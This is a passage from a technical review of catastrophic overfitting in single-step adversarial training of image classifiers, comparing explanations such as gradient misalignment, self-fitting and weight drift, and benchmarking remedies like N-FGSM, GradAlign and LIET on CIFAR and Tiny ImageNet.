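$$L_c=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\ell(x_{\text{grey}},c;\theta)\big).$$

Before attacking a training image with label y, they add or subtract that label's pattern, L_y, with equal probability and compute the FGSM gradient at the resulting point. The pattern then appears in both directions, so its direction is a less reliable clue to the label. They recompute the patterns every ten batches on CIFAR-10 because the network's gradients keep changing.

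The method also penalizes differences between the network's predictions on clean and attacked images, and it uses non-uniform label smoothing, which gives the wrong classes some probability in unequal amounts.

In the benchmark results that Pan reproduces for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, LIET reached 49.99% accuracy under AutoAttack. FGSM-PGI, a method that starts from earlier perturbations and penalizes changes in the prediction, reached 49.89% without removing label patterns. Since label patterns barely transferred between images at this budget, LIET had little to remove, and its success probably comes more from the varied starting points and the prediction penalty.

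At 16/255, where the patterns did transfer, Pan, Tang and colleagues report a much larger difference, with LIET reaching 25.22% under AutoAttack and FGSM-PGI reaching 0.11%. This fits the idea that label information matters more at large budgets. But N-FGSM, the method from *Make Some Noise*, reached 22.50% in the same comparison. It starts from stronger random noise and does nothing specific to the label, so a method does not have to remove label patterns to keep a network robust. Each score comes from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy in that run, so the scores do not show whether the network stayed robust until the end of training.

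The results therefore support label information as a contributing factor at 16/255, but they do not establish it as the cause. A simple control would run LIET with the pattern of a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one. This would keep the starting points just as varied and the prediction penalty unchanged, but the step would no longer target the correct label. If this version also prevented the collapse, removing label information could not be the reason LIET works.

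### A test with a second network

These experiments all test whether a collapsed network responds to perturbations computed from its own weights. Training a second network could reveal what kind of information the perturbations contain. For each image, an experimenter would draw a random label, compute the FGSM perturbation for that label on the collapsed network, and train the second network to predict the label from the perturbed image. Because the label is random, the original image contains no information about it, and guessing would be correct 10% of the time.

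The experimenter would train one version of the second network on the perturbation alone and another on the perturbation together with the clean image, then test both on new images.

| Second network's result | What it would indicate |
|---|---|
| Succeeds with the perturbation alone | The label leaves a pattern shared between images |
| Succeeds only with the picture as well | The label signal depends on the image |
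| Fails with both | The label may be readable only with the collapsed network's weights, or the second network was too weak to find it |

Even if the second network could predict the labels, this would not show that the collapsed network uses them, since perturbations from a healthy network also differ by class. The collapsed network would also need the wrong-label test, with a healthy network as a control for both tests. Running both tests at 8/255 and 16/255, with and without random starts, would show whether the published results differ because of the budget or the training attack. If the second network could predict the labels but the collapsed network did not use them, the perturbations would contain label information without working as a signal to the collapsed network.

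## Does the loss of linearity come first?

FGSM and PGD can only diverge if the loss is non-linear, so the loss of linearity can't come after the collapse. It could come well before the collapse and cause it, or be the same event measured in another way, or both could follow from an earlier change in the weights.

Measurements taken once per epoch can't distinguish these possibilities. An epoch of CIFAR-10 has about 390 batches at the common batch size of 128, and robustness can disappear within 75 batches. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw alignment and PGD accuracy fall in the same epoch, either one could have fallen hundreds of batches before the other. Per-epoch logs also give little warning. Pan computed two standard warning statistics, the variance of a curve and the correlation between its successive values, for 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from a public benchmark. They gave a warning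 in only 3 runs. The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy was also an unreliable warning, because healthy runs had gaps of 15 points too.

### The collapse batch by batch

Pan made finer measurements by saving his plain FGSM networks, trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, every 25 to 100 batches. The cosine between the training attack and a PGD direction fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. PGD-10 accuracy fell only after that, within about 75 batches.

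This is good evidence that the attack weakens before most of the robustness disappears, but how far in advance is uncertain. In the series with checkpoints 100 batches apart, the cosine was 0.82 at the last healthy checkpoint and 0.00 at the next, which rules out a decline lasting 200 batches. The runs may have differed, but the longer decline also comes from smoothed curves, and smoothing spreads a sudden drop over neighbouring checkpoints.

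Pan found a possible warning sign even earlier. In the last 3,000 batches before robustness fell, the variance of the cosine grew 150- to 280-fold, and the correlation between successive values rose from about 0.7 to 0.88. Both statistics often rise near a tipping point because the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances. However, those 3,000 batches include the cosine's decline, and a steep trend at the end of a series also raises both.

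The cosine compares two attacks, so it measures linearity only indirectly. *SORA* measured gradient alignment itself during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. It also measured PertAlign, the cosine between the gradient that produces the attack and the gradient at the attacked image. PertAlign takes almost no extra computation because training already computes both gradients. Both began to drop around batch 3,775, before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated around batch 3,825. In another run, PertAlign fell, recovered and fell again as the network lost its robustness, regained it and then lost it permanently.

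The cosine falls only 50 batches before accuracy does, and part of that gap may come from how accuracy is measured. The cosine can fall by any amount, but an image counts as misclassified only when the attack raises a wrong class's score above the correct one's. If PGD's advantage over FGSM grew steadily, an image on which the correct class led by 1.0 would be misclassified before one with a lead of 1.6. Average accuracy could then lag behind the cosine even if a single change affected both.

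Pan followed 1,000 validation images through the collapse and found such an order. Of the images that were robust at the start, 16% lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image. Before the collapse, the correct class had a median lead of 1.02 on these early images and 1.62 on the others. Images lost robustness in a similar order in an independently trained network, with a rank correlation of 0.48. Since a little under half of all images were initially robust, the early group accounts for about 7 points of robust accuracy. Some robustness was probably disappearing while the cosine was still declining.

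### A flat path to the collapsed weights

To see what the network gains or loses on the way, Pan compared its current weights θ with their running average, which he updated after every batch:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar\theta+0.0005\,\theta .$$

He then moved in a straight line from the average to the current weights,

$$\theta(\alpha)=\bar\theta+\alpha(\theta-\bar\theta),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1,$$

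and recomputed the FGSM attack at each point. He did this for 12 checkpoints, six before the collapse and six after it. For each averaged network, he first re-estimated the statistics used by batch normalization, because with outdated statistics these networks perform no better than chance.

The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path, while PGD-10 accuracy fell by more than two-thirds on the six paths from after the collapse. The decline steepened 60% to 80% of the way along. An optimizer following these paths would therefore not have to cross a barrier of high training loss to reach the collapsed state.

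Calling the paths "flat" may understate how much the loss varied, because label smoothing keeps the loss well above zero. Pan used smoothing of 0.4, which in its standard form sets a target probability of 0.64 for the correct class and 0.04 for each of the other nine. No network can get its loss below about 1.44 with these targets. If the loss were 1.9, for example, a change of 7.5% would be 0.14, almost a third of the 0.46 that training could still remove.

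### Blind directions

Pan calls a direction v in the space of weights blind if moving along it hardly changes the training loss L but destroys PGD-10 accuracy R:

$$|L(\theta+\alpha v)-L(\theta)|\le a\,\alpha,\qquad |R(\theta+\alpha v)-R(\theta)|\ge b\,\alpha,\qquad b\gg a .$$

He expresses each change relative to the original level of L or R. The definition covers only measurements, not what the direction does inside the network.

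Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient of L. With a learning rate η, the expected movement along v in one update is

$$-\eta\,\nabla L\cdot v ,$$

which is no larger than about ηa because L is nearly constant along v. R does not appear in the update at all. If the noise from randomly chosen batches has carried the weights along v, nothing brings them back, however much robustness the network has lost. This is the missing restoring force, and it offers an answer to Pan's own question of why an optimizer that kept the network robust one epoch earlier can't make it robust again.

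It does not explain why the weights leave the robust region. If noise alone moved them, the time of the collapse should vary widely, but Pan's three runs all collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. Two networks also lost their images in a similar order, which suggests a systematic push. Such a push can be very weak, because its effect grows in proportion to the number of updates, whereas the effect of noise grows with the square root of that number. If the push is one hundredth as large as the noise in each update, their total effects are equal after 10,000 updates, or about 26 epochs.

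Pan accepts that the drift is biased in plain FGSM training, but his argument about averaged weights assumes that it has no persistent bias. He describes his propositions as informal, and the one about averaging combines two incompatible assumptions. In it, the squared displacement along a blind direction grows in proportion to the number of updates T, while that of the running average shrinks as 1/T. Growth in proportion to T fits a random walk, but the squared displacement of a random walk's running average also grows, about a third as fast. It would shrink as 1/T only if the weights fluctuated around a fixed point, and then they wouldn't drift away.

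A simpler explanation for why the averaged network stayed robust during the collapse is that it lags behind the current one. Over 100 batches, the average takes only 5% of its value from the new weights. The benchmark runs partly fit this explanation. On CIFAR-100, the averaged network collapsed 1 to 29 epochs after the current one in all nine runs that could be compared. On CIFAR-10, it collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in 4 of 11 runs, but in the other seven it did not collapse within 100 epochs, which is hard to explain by delay alone.

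Pan's example of a blind direction also has a problem, because the direction wouldn't be flat in his own runs, which use smoothed labels. The example is a change in the last layer that widens the lead of the correct class without altering any prediction. With the usual loss, the gradient shrinks towards zero as the lead grows, so attacks with few steps stall. But with smoothed labels, the loss is lowest when the correct class leads by about 2.8, so widening the lead lowers the loss up to that point and raises it beyond.

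### Resetting the weights

If the collapse is a drift that training can't reverse, moving the weights back should help. Pan replaced the current weights with their average whenever PGD-10 accuracy on validation images fell more than 8 points below its best value. He applied this rule to a different single-step method, which adds two penalties on the difference between the scores for clean and attacked images. Two of four runs collapsed without resets, while none of the four runs with resets did. The runs with resets averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack.

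Three of the four runs never triggered a reset, including one whose seed had led to a collapse without the rule. Pan notes that adding measurements changes the sequence of random numbers and therefore which seeds collapse. The evidence for a rescue therefore comes mainly from the remaining seed. The evidence from that seed is quite strong, because a single reset at epoch 18, chosen in advance, worked almost as well as the rule and ended at 49.99%.

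The timing of the first reset was critical. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, training was identical up to epoch 18, but the first reset came one epoch later and the run ended at 7.94%. Pan says the run failed because the average had already absorbed some of the drift. This is consistent with an average that merely lags behind the weights.

Resets did not rescue plain FGSM training. The run ended at 38.34% under AutoAttack, which only matches the benchmark's result for a running average without resets. Pulling the weights continuously towards the average left 0.00%. With no limit on resets, the weights were reset 68 times in 100 epochs, each time to an average that was itself losing robustness. Pan's explanation of the averaged weights therefore fails for plain FGSM, the method in which he traced the collapse batch by batch. The missing restoring force may still apply there, but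 something must also be pushing the weights in a particular direction.

The drift is also hard to locate. Pan took the fifth of the layers' weight arrays that had changed most and restored them to their values from before the collapse. PGD-10 accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse, and restoring a random selection of the same size lowered it. Eight convolutional layers in the later half of the network accounted for 58% of the squared change in the weights. But the later half of a ResNet-18 holds over nine-tenths of its weights, so the early layers probably changed more per weight. The result may therefore be consistent with Lin and colleagues' finding that the early layers distort sooner and more severely.

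### The mixed Hessian

*A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, attributes the collapse to the rapid growth of the mixed Hessian. The Hessian that measures curvature takes both derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. A mixed Hessian takes one with respect to the pixels and the other with respect to the weights:

$$M_{ij}=\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial x_i\,\partial\theta_j}.$$

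After a weight update Δθ, the gradient that FGSM uses changes by approximately MΔθ. If M is large, even a small update can change the attack's direction.

The size of the mixed Hessian is a different property from local linearity. If the loss is θx, with one weight θ and one pixel x, it is linear in x for every θ, so its curvature in x is zero, but its mixed Hessian is 1. The mixed Hessian could therefore grow before linearity is lost, while a single gradient step still finds the worst perturbation.

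A similar model shows how growth in the mixed Hessian could make training unstable. Suppose a perturbation δ changes the loss by mθδ, where m is the mixed Hessian. The slope at the image is mθ, so FGSM raises the loss by εm|θ|. One update with learning rate η then reduces the size of θ by ηεm and the size of the slope by ηεm². If this reduction is larger than the slope, the slope changes sign and the next attack points the opposite way. Doubling m quadruples the reduction, so modest growth can be enough to cause overshooting. The loss remains linear in δ throughout, so for robustness to collapse, the unstable attack direction would still have to lead to a curved loss.

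The paper supports its explanation by analyzing training dynamics and by adding a regularizer to stabilize them. The regularizer is based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It prevented the collapse and made single-step training at least as robust as multi-step training. It also improved multi-step training.

That last result makes the regularizer more useful but less informative about the cause, since it evidently helps in ways other than preventing a collapse. We should also expect the mixed Hessian to grow in any abrupt collapse. In Pan's run, the FGSM and PGD directions lost all similarity within 100 updates, so a limited change in the weights must have altered the gradients drastically. Showing that the mixed Hessian drives the collapse would require evidence that it starts growing before alignment falls.

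The two accounts could also describe the same movement of the weights. Along a blind direction v, the product ∇L · v is close to zero, but Mv can be large. Moving along v then barely changes the training loss but can sharply change the gradients that determine the attack. The mixed Hessian M would explain why this drift does so much damage, and the lack of a restoring force would explain why training doesn't reverse it. Measuring M along Pan's interpolated paths would test this.

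### The order of events

The table combines these measurements with earlier ones. The networks, budgets and training attacks differ, so each entry gives the timing relative to the loss of robustness in its own run.

| Signal | When it appears | Observed by |
|---|---|---|
| Larger and more persistent fluctuations in the FGSM–PGD cosine | Over the last 3,000 batches before the fall | Pan |
| A few abnormal adversarial examples | Before the fall | Lin |
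| Decline in the FGSM–PGD cosine | 200–300 batches before | Pan |
| Decline in gradient alignment and PertAlign | About 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy separate | *SORA* |
| Rise in the share of abnormal examples, and in the difference between clean and attacked predictions | After the two accuracies separate | *SORA* |
| Misclassification at a fifth of the FGSM step | After PGD-10 accuracy reaches zero | Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli |
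| Frequent prediction of a random label used in the attack | Increases over the following epochs | He and colleagues |

Abnormal examples, whose loss the attack lowers, appear twice because the two measurements differ in sensitivity. Lin takes even a few of them as a sign of slight distortion, while *SORA* tracks their share of each batch, which a few examples would barely change.

The early fall in alignment shows that the loss starts to become non-linear before robustness has gone, but not that one causes the other. A drift in the weights could reduce alignment first and accuracy a little later, without the misalignment causing the drop in accuracy. The steep second rise in curvature that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues saw at the collapse, which they attribute to the way the network combines features, doesn't establish a cause either. To test for one, researchers have to change alignment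 and see whether robustness follows. *SORA* adjusts its attack when alignment falls, but on CIFAR-10 it almost never had to shorten the step, so its success there is little evidence of whether falling alignment is a useful warning.

A network can also lose robustness without this warning. In one of Pan's runs with the two penalties, accuracy on test images under 50-step PGD had fallen to 25.6% by the end of training. The cosine was still 0.854 and PGD-10 accuracy on validation images was 59.2%, so the measurements made during training did not reveal the failure. Pan thinks the network had memorized the validation distribution.

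Of the proposed triggers, self-fitting fits the timeline worst, because the match rate in the random-label test by He and colleagues kept rising long after robustness was lost. But they ran the test only once per epoch, so a weak label signal could have emerged in the last few hundred batches before the collapse. Repeating the test on checkpoints 25 batches apart would show whether the match rate rises above 10% before alignment starts to fall.

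## What attempts to prevent the collapse reveal about its cause

Every explanation of the collapse has inspired a remedy that works in some setting. Researchers have kept single-step training robust by aligning gradients, choosing a step length for each image, suppressing activation differences, removing label patterns and resetting the weights to their running average. These successes cannot all confirm the theories behind them, because a remedy usually changes several properties of a network at once. These properties occur together in a collapsed network, so preventing one tends to prevent the others.

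A remedy that fails can be more informative than one that works. Suppose a remedy has a 90% chance of working if theory A is true and an 80% chance if theory B is true. Success then multiplies the odds of A over B by only about 1.1 (0.9/0.8), whereas failure halves them (0.1/0.2). The most useful experiments are therefore those in which the theories predict different results, or in which training collapses despite meeting a condition that, according to one theory, should prevent collapse.

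### Random starts and the diversity hypothesis

Wong and colleagues believed that random starts help by making the attacks more diverse. Plain FGSM moves every pixel up or down by exactly ε, so its perturbations always lie at the corners of the permitted range. With a random start, a perturbation can end anywhere inside that range, so the network cannot specialize in the corners.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD-10 and pushing every pixel of the finished perturbation to +ε or −ε. The network trained only on corners, but it reached 50.64% PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training. Training on corners is therefore harmless if the attack finds damaging ones. The result also counts against the strong form of boundary distortion, in which the attack's fixed length causes the collapse. These perturbations were as long as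 FGSM's and differed only in how their direction was chosen.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed instead that random starts help by shortening the perturbation. For an image with d pixel values and a step of size α between 0 and 2ε, they showed that the root-mean-square length of an FGSM-RS perturbation is

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}} .$$

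A plain FGSM perturbation has length ε√d. With the step of 1.25ε that Wong and colleagues recommended, the formula gives a length of 0.89ε√d. At ε = 8/255, this is about the length of a plain FGSM perturbation with ε = 7/255. With a step of 2ε, the clipped perturbation is as long as plain FGSM's, which fits Wong and colleagues' finding that FGSM-RS collapses if the step is too large.

If the length of the perturbation is what matters, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should do as well as FGSM-RS. With early stopping, it reached 45.35% PGD accuracy, compared with 45.60% for FGSM-RS and 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full step. Because all three runs used early stopping, these figures compare only the robustness each method reached before any collapse. But plain FGSM networks trained with smaller perturbation budgets also kept their robustness without early stopping, even when Andriushchenko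 and Flammarion tested them at larger budgets.

When an attack is already accurate, a random start mainly weakens it by shortening the perturbation. In two-step PGD training with steps of ε/2, adding a random start lowered PGD accuracy from 48.43% to 45.06%, and doubling the step size raised it back to 48.07%.

### Noise that does not shorten the perturbation

N-FGSM, the method from *Make Some Noise*, breaks the link between noise and shorter perturbations. It draws the starting noise from a range wider than the budget and does not clip the result. Suppose the noise on each pixel lies between −2ε and 2ε, and the gradient step has size ε. If the direction of the step is independent of the noise, the root-mean-square perturbation per pixel is

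$$\sqrt{\frac{(2\varepsilon)^2}{3}+\varepsilon^2}\approx 1.53\,\varepsilon ,$$

about half as long again as plain FGSM's. As Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues point out, N-FGSM prevents the collapse with larger perturbations, which the account based on length would not predict.

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, arrived at a similar method by simplifying GradAlign, the penalty on misaligned gradients. They first replaced the gradient comparison with a comparison of the network's predictions on two attacked images, one made from the clean image and one from a noisy copy. This took about half as long to train as GradAlign and worked slightly better. They then removed the comparison and trained only on the attacked noisy copies.

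Adding noise to the images was enough to prevent the collapse. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, the network reached 29.40% accuracy under PGD and 21.24% under AutoAttack, compared with 27.00% and 18.56% for GradAlign in the same experiments. This method treats the noise as part of the image, so the FGSM perturbation keeps its full length. When Niu and colleagues also gave the attack a random start, which shortens the perturbation, PGD accuracy fell to 25.84%, as one would expect.

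The noise had to be strong at this budget. With noise of up to ε, PGD accuracy averaged 16.36% with a standard deviation of 13 points, so some runs probably collapsed. With noise of up to 2ε, it averaged 28.30% and varied by only 0.21 points. FGSM-RS cannot use noise that strong because its starting point has to stay within the budget.

Niu and colleagues then tested whether noise helps only by making the training images more varied. They tried Cutout, which blanks out a square, Mixup, which blends two images, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. All three left PGD accuracy at 0.00%. Of the four alterations, only noise raised gradient alignment, and it also did so in ordinary training. A four-filter network trained with noise also lacked the noise-sensitive Laplace filter that had appeared with plain FGSM.

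Both original claims therefore hold in a weaker form. Diversity is unnecessary if the attack is accurate or the step is short, but wide random variation can still stabilize single-step training. Shorter perturbations also help and may explain most of the benefit of FGSM-RS, but noise can help in other ways. The measurements by Niu and colleagues favour the explanation that noise reduces gradient misalignment, since it made the loss more linear without any penalty for non-linearity. They do not rule out other explanations, because strong noise would also obscure weak image features and make any label signal in the perturbation harder to detect.

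### Starting from an adversarial point

A random start does not make the attack stronger, so a more damaging starting point might work better. He et al. tested an extreme version on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. They ran seven steps of PGD on each training image and then added the single-step perturbation from there. The network still collapsed, and it was less stable than with a random start. It sometimes regained its robustness but lost it again when training continued long enough.

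The self-fitting explanation predicts that better starting points alone will not prevent the collapse. However damaging the starting point is, the last step still uses the true label, so it can add a signal that the network learns to use. He and colleagues conclude that preventing the collapse also requires a penalty that discourages the network from using that signal.

The gradient misalignment and boundary distortion explanations can also account for the result, because a long final step can undo the seven short ones. Suppose PGD has moved a pixel to its most damaging value, 8/255 above the original. If the gradient there points slightly downwards, a full step of 16/255 moves the pixel to 8/255 below the original, where the perturbation may be harmless. The experiment would separate the explanations better if the final step were short. Self-fitting would then predict a collapse only if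 a step that small could still carry a readable label, while the other two would predict stable training.

### Which gradients to align

The explanations predict different results if GradAlign compares the clean image's gradient with that of the FGSM-attacked image instead of a randomly perturbed copy. If non-linearity is the problem, this version should also work, since it penalizes gradient changes along the path the attack takes. He et al. expect it to fail. They argue that the FGSM image contains self-information, so the network can keep the penalty low while still using that information. A randomly perturbed image contains none, so aligning its gradient with the clean image's forces the network to rely on the picture.

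He et al. write that aligning the gradients at the clean and FGSM images cannot prevent the collapse, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion write that it does, with results similar to GradAlign's. Neither group gives figures for this version of the penalty. He et al. usually trained for 100 epochs without weight decay, while Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained for 30 epochs with a different learning-rate schedule. A penalty strong enough for 30 epochs might be too weak for 100.

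The best published evidence comes from CURE, the related penalty that compares gradients at the same two points. CURE prevented the collapse in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, which favours their side of the disagreement and weakens the case for self-fitting. The result is not decisive, because CURE also penalizes differences in the gradients' length, and that could have stabilized training instead.

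### Removing fine detail from the images

If the data feature explanation is right, changing the images should be able to prevent the collapse as well as cause it. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by removing the fine detail from CIFAR-10 images before training. They built on a proposal by Grabinski and colleagues, who suspected that the layers that reduce the resolution of a network's features distort fine detail and so contribute to the collapse.

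| Budget and images | PGD accuracy after FGSM training | PGD accuracy after PGD training | Clean accuracy after FGSM training | Clean accuracy after PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255, original | 0.0% | 50.6% | 85.6% | 80.9% |
| 8/255, filtered | 47.0% | 49.7% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| 16/255, original | 0.0% | 29.2% | 76.3% | 68.0% |
| 16/255, filtered | 0.0% | 28.4% | 78.6% | 66.9% |

Filtering hardly affected PGD training, so the broader shapes contain nearly everything a network needs to become robust. At 8/255, filtering also brought FGSM training within three points of PGD training. At 16/255, it did not help, and neither did the filter that Grabinski and colleagues placed inside the network.

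Filtering the images prevents the collapse at a perturbation budget of 8/255, which supports the data feature explanation, but explaining why it fails at 16/255 requires an additional assumption. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that some of the broader features left after filtering are robust at 8/255 but not at 16/255, so they can still cause the collapse at the larger budget. This is plausible, but without a way to identify those features in advance, the explanation could fit either result.

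Self-fitting, by contrast, is consistent with the failure at 16/255 but not the success at 8/255, because filtering the images should make a high-frequency label signal easier to learn. Gradient misalignment leads to no definite prediction, though noise-sensitive filters are less useful to a network when the images contain no fine detail for them to detect.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also tested two existing remedies, N-FGSM and GradAlign, on their images with injected class patterns. Both prevented the collapse, but at some pattern strengths they needed more noise or a stronger penalty than usual. Stronger settings also lowered the curvature of the loss. The amount of smoothing a network needs therefore depends on its training data, a factor that explanations based only on the attack or the loss surface omit.

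### Multi-step training with long steps

Adding gradient steps to the attack does not always prevent the collapse, which suggests that the use of a single gradient is not the only cause. He et al. varied the number and size of PGD steps in training with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and recorded the lowest PGD-10 accuracy in the second half of each run. When the steps were 12/255 or longer, adding more did not prevent the collapse. For a fixed number of steps, robustness first rose with the step size, as the attack became stronger, and then fell, eventually to almost zero.

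Adding steps to the attack may not help if each step is too large. Suppose the loss peaks when a pixel moves up by 8/255. With steps of 12/255, the attack moves the pixel from 0 to 12/255, where the gradient points down, so the next step returns it to 0. Further steps repeat this cycle, and the pixel never gets closer than 4/255 to the peak. With steps of 2/255, it reaches the peak after four steps.

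The boundary distortion and gradient misalignment explanations both predict this result, because both concern how far the attack moves before it recomputes the gradient. Self-fitting also predicts it if a long last step leaves label information in the perturbation that the network can detect. He et al. present the result as an extension of the self-fitting theory, but the experiment does not measure whether the networks use that information.

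Free adversarial training fits the same pattern. It uses each batch several times in a row, each time updating the weights and the perturbation together and moving the perturbation by a full step of ε. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion used each batch eight times, the network reached 45.90% PGD accuracy at ε = 8/255 but 0% at 16/255.

### How the explanations fare

The table compares these results with four explanations. It leaves out feature overriding, which describes how a collapsed network makes its predictions but is little help in predicting which training methods will cause the collapse.

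| Result | Gradient misalignment | Boundary distortion | Data features | Self-fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training on full-length perturbations stays stable | Predicted | Contradicts the claim that fixed length is the cause | Predicted, because PGD limits curvature | Fits if short steps leave no readable label |
| Strong noise prevents the collapse without shortening the attack | Fits, and alignment rises | Fits if varying the endpoint is enough | Fits, and curvature falls | Fits if noise obscures the label |
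| A PGD-7 start fails at 16/255 | Fits, because the last step is long | Fits, because the last step is long | No clear prediction | Predicted |
| Aligning clean and FGSM gradients (reports conflict) | Predicts success | Predicts success | Predicts success | Predicts failure |
| Removing fine detail works at 8/255 but not at 16/255 | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Success predicted, failure needs an added assumption | Failure fits, success needs an added assumption |
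| Multi-step training with long steps collapses | Predicted | Predicted | Fits if long steps fail to limit curvature | Predicted |

Gradient misalignment needs the fewest added assumptions to explain these results, partly because it is the most limited claim. It describes when a gradient step will fail, and most of these experiments change the step or the smoothness of the loss. It does little to explain why the loss becomes non-linear, which is the question the filtering experiment addresses.

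### Comparing methods under one protocol

If one explanation were clearly right, methods based on it might consistently do better than the others, but published scores are hard to compare because researchers use different networks and training schedules. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented over twenty methods and trained them all for 100 epochs with the same settings. They used ResNet-18 for the two CIFAR datasets and PreActResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

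The table gives AutoAttack accuracy as the mean and standard deviation over three random seeds. All the methods in it use a running average of the weights.

| Method | Main idea | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | None | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 16.62 ± 0.54% | 14.87 ± 3.77% |
| FGSM-RS | Random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 21.42 ± 2.24% | 16.33 ± 0.67% |
| N-FGSM | Stronger noise | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 24.86 ± 0.46% | 18.79 ± 0.08% |
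| GradAlign | Aligned gradients | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 25.37 ± 0.14% | 17.87 ± 0.19% |
| ELLE | Local linearity | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 21.21 ± 2.37% | 18.81 ± 0.21% |
| Per-image step | Boundary distortion | 38.33 ± 1.55% | 18.83 ± 0.73% | 11.94 ± 0.12% |
| N-FGSM with AAER | Fewer abnormal examples | 47.38 ± 0.18% | 22.74 ± 1.17% | Not reported |
| FGSM-PGI | Earlier perturbations as starting points | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 26.29 ± 0.16% | 19.55 ± 0.11% |
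| LIET | Removed label patterns | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 19.88 ± 0.09% |
| Multi-step PGD | More accurate attack | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 19.77 ± 0.16% |

These scores don't reliably indicate which networks collapsed. Pan and Yao tested each network's checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on validation images, so a later collapse would not affect the score. That is how plain FGSM could score 37.28% on CIFAR-10, even though it usually ends training with no robustness at this budget.

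N-FGSM and GradAlign are based on different ideas, but their CIFAR-10 scores differ by less than the variation between seeds. On Tiny ImageNet, N-FGSM did slightly better and took less than a quarter of the time. Adding AAER, the penalty on abnormal examples, to N-FGSM did not improve its score on CIFAR-10 and lowered it on CIFAR-100. N-FGSM may already have prevented most abnormal examples, so this result does not show that they are unimportant.

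Among the single-step methods in the table, LIET came closest to multi-step PGD on both CIFAR datasets and slightly surpassed it on Tiny ImageNet, in less than half the time. LIET led FGSM-PGI, which does not remove label patterns, by at most 0.35 points across the three datasets. Pan and Yao also co-wrote the paper that introduced LIET.

On CIFAR-10, the method that chooses a step for each image reached 51.46% accuracy under 50-step PGD but only 38.33% under AutoAttack. That 13-point gap is suspiciously large compared with GradAlign's gap of about 5 points. Controlling the loss along one line evidently leaves weaknesses that PGD often misses.

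In a smaller comparison, You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, tested whether a smoother loss helps existing methods. Let z be the network's output scores for the clean image and z′ its scores for the attacked one. They replaced the usual training loss ℓ(z′) with an upper bound on it:

$$\ell(z')\le \ell(z)+(z'-z)\cdot\nabla_z\ell(z)+\tfrac14\|z'-z\|_2^2 .$$

The last two terms discourage the network from changing its scores under attack. On CIFAR-10, they raised AutoAttack accuracy from 45.17% to 47.00% for N-FGSM and from 45.75% to 47.33% for GradAlign, but lowered it from 43.34% to 38.48% for FGSM-RS. You and Lee attribute this drop to FGSM-RS's poor perturbations, since smoothing the network around uninformative points may not help much. If so, smoothing cannot replace an accurate attack. But FGSM-RS varied by over 5 points between seeds in Pan and Yao's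 benchmark, so the drop could also be chance.

### Cheaper ways to keep the loss linear

ELLE also encourages local linearity but avoids much of GradAlign's computation, so it directly tests the misalignment explanation. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, ELLE took 2,943 seconds on CIFAR-10 and GradAlign took 5,612. A version of ELLE, ELLE-A, reduced the time by a similar amount in You and Lee's results. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.52%, about the same as FGSM-RS and two percentage points below GradAlign.

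ELLE's CIFAR-10 score averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, which suggests that one run failed. Three runs would give those figures if two scored about 47% and the third about 3%. The failure barely shows under PGD-10, where accuracy averaged 50.74% with a standard deviation of only 3.46 points. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues had seen something similar on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. After they induced a collapse with injected patterns, PGD no longer found damaging perturbations, but AutoAttack did.

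A linearity penalty can leave a network vulnerable while its accuracy under PGD looks normal. The penalty may only have been too weak in the run where this happened, since a network can satisfy it at the points where training measures it and remain non-linear elsewhere. Measuring gradient alignment in that run would show whether the loss had stayed linear. If it had, that would be strong evidence against the misalignment explanation.

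*SORA* takes the opposite approach and shortens the attack when the loss becomes less linear. Let p be the signs of the gradient g at the start of the attack, and g′ the gradient at its end. The method keeps a running average v of the ratio

$$\frac{p\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1},$$

which compares the slope along the attack direction at the two points. The ratio is 1 for a linear loss. The maximum step for the next batch is 0.02/(1 − v), up to a limit of 2ε. At ε = 8/255, the step begins to shrink when v falls below about 0.68, and at v = 0 it is only 5/255.

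PathMNIST, the set of medical tissue images, is a better test of this method than CIFAR-10 because the step size changed throughout training there instead of staying at its limit. The adaptive method reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack on PathMNIST, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM. Removing the adaptive step size lowered PGD-10 accuracy from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random variation between pixels lowered it only to 45.35%.

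These results support the idea that a single gradient step works if the loss is approximately linear over the length of the step. They also suggest that noise with fixed settings is not a general remedy, although N-FGSM did much better on ImageNet-100, with 15.52% compared with 18.56% for the adaptive method.

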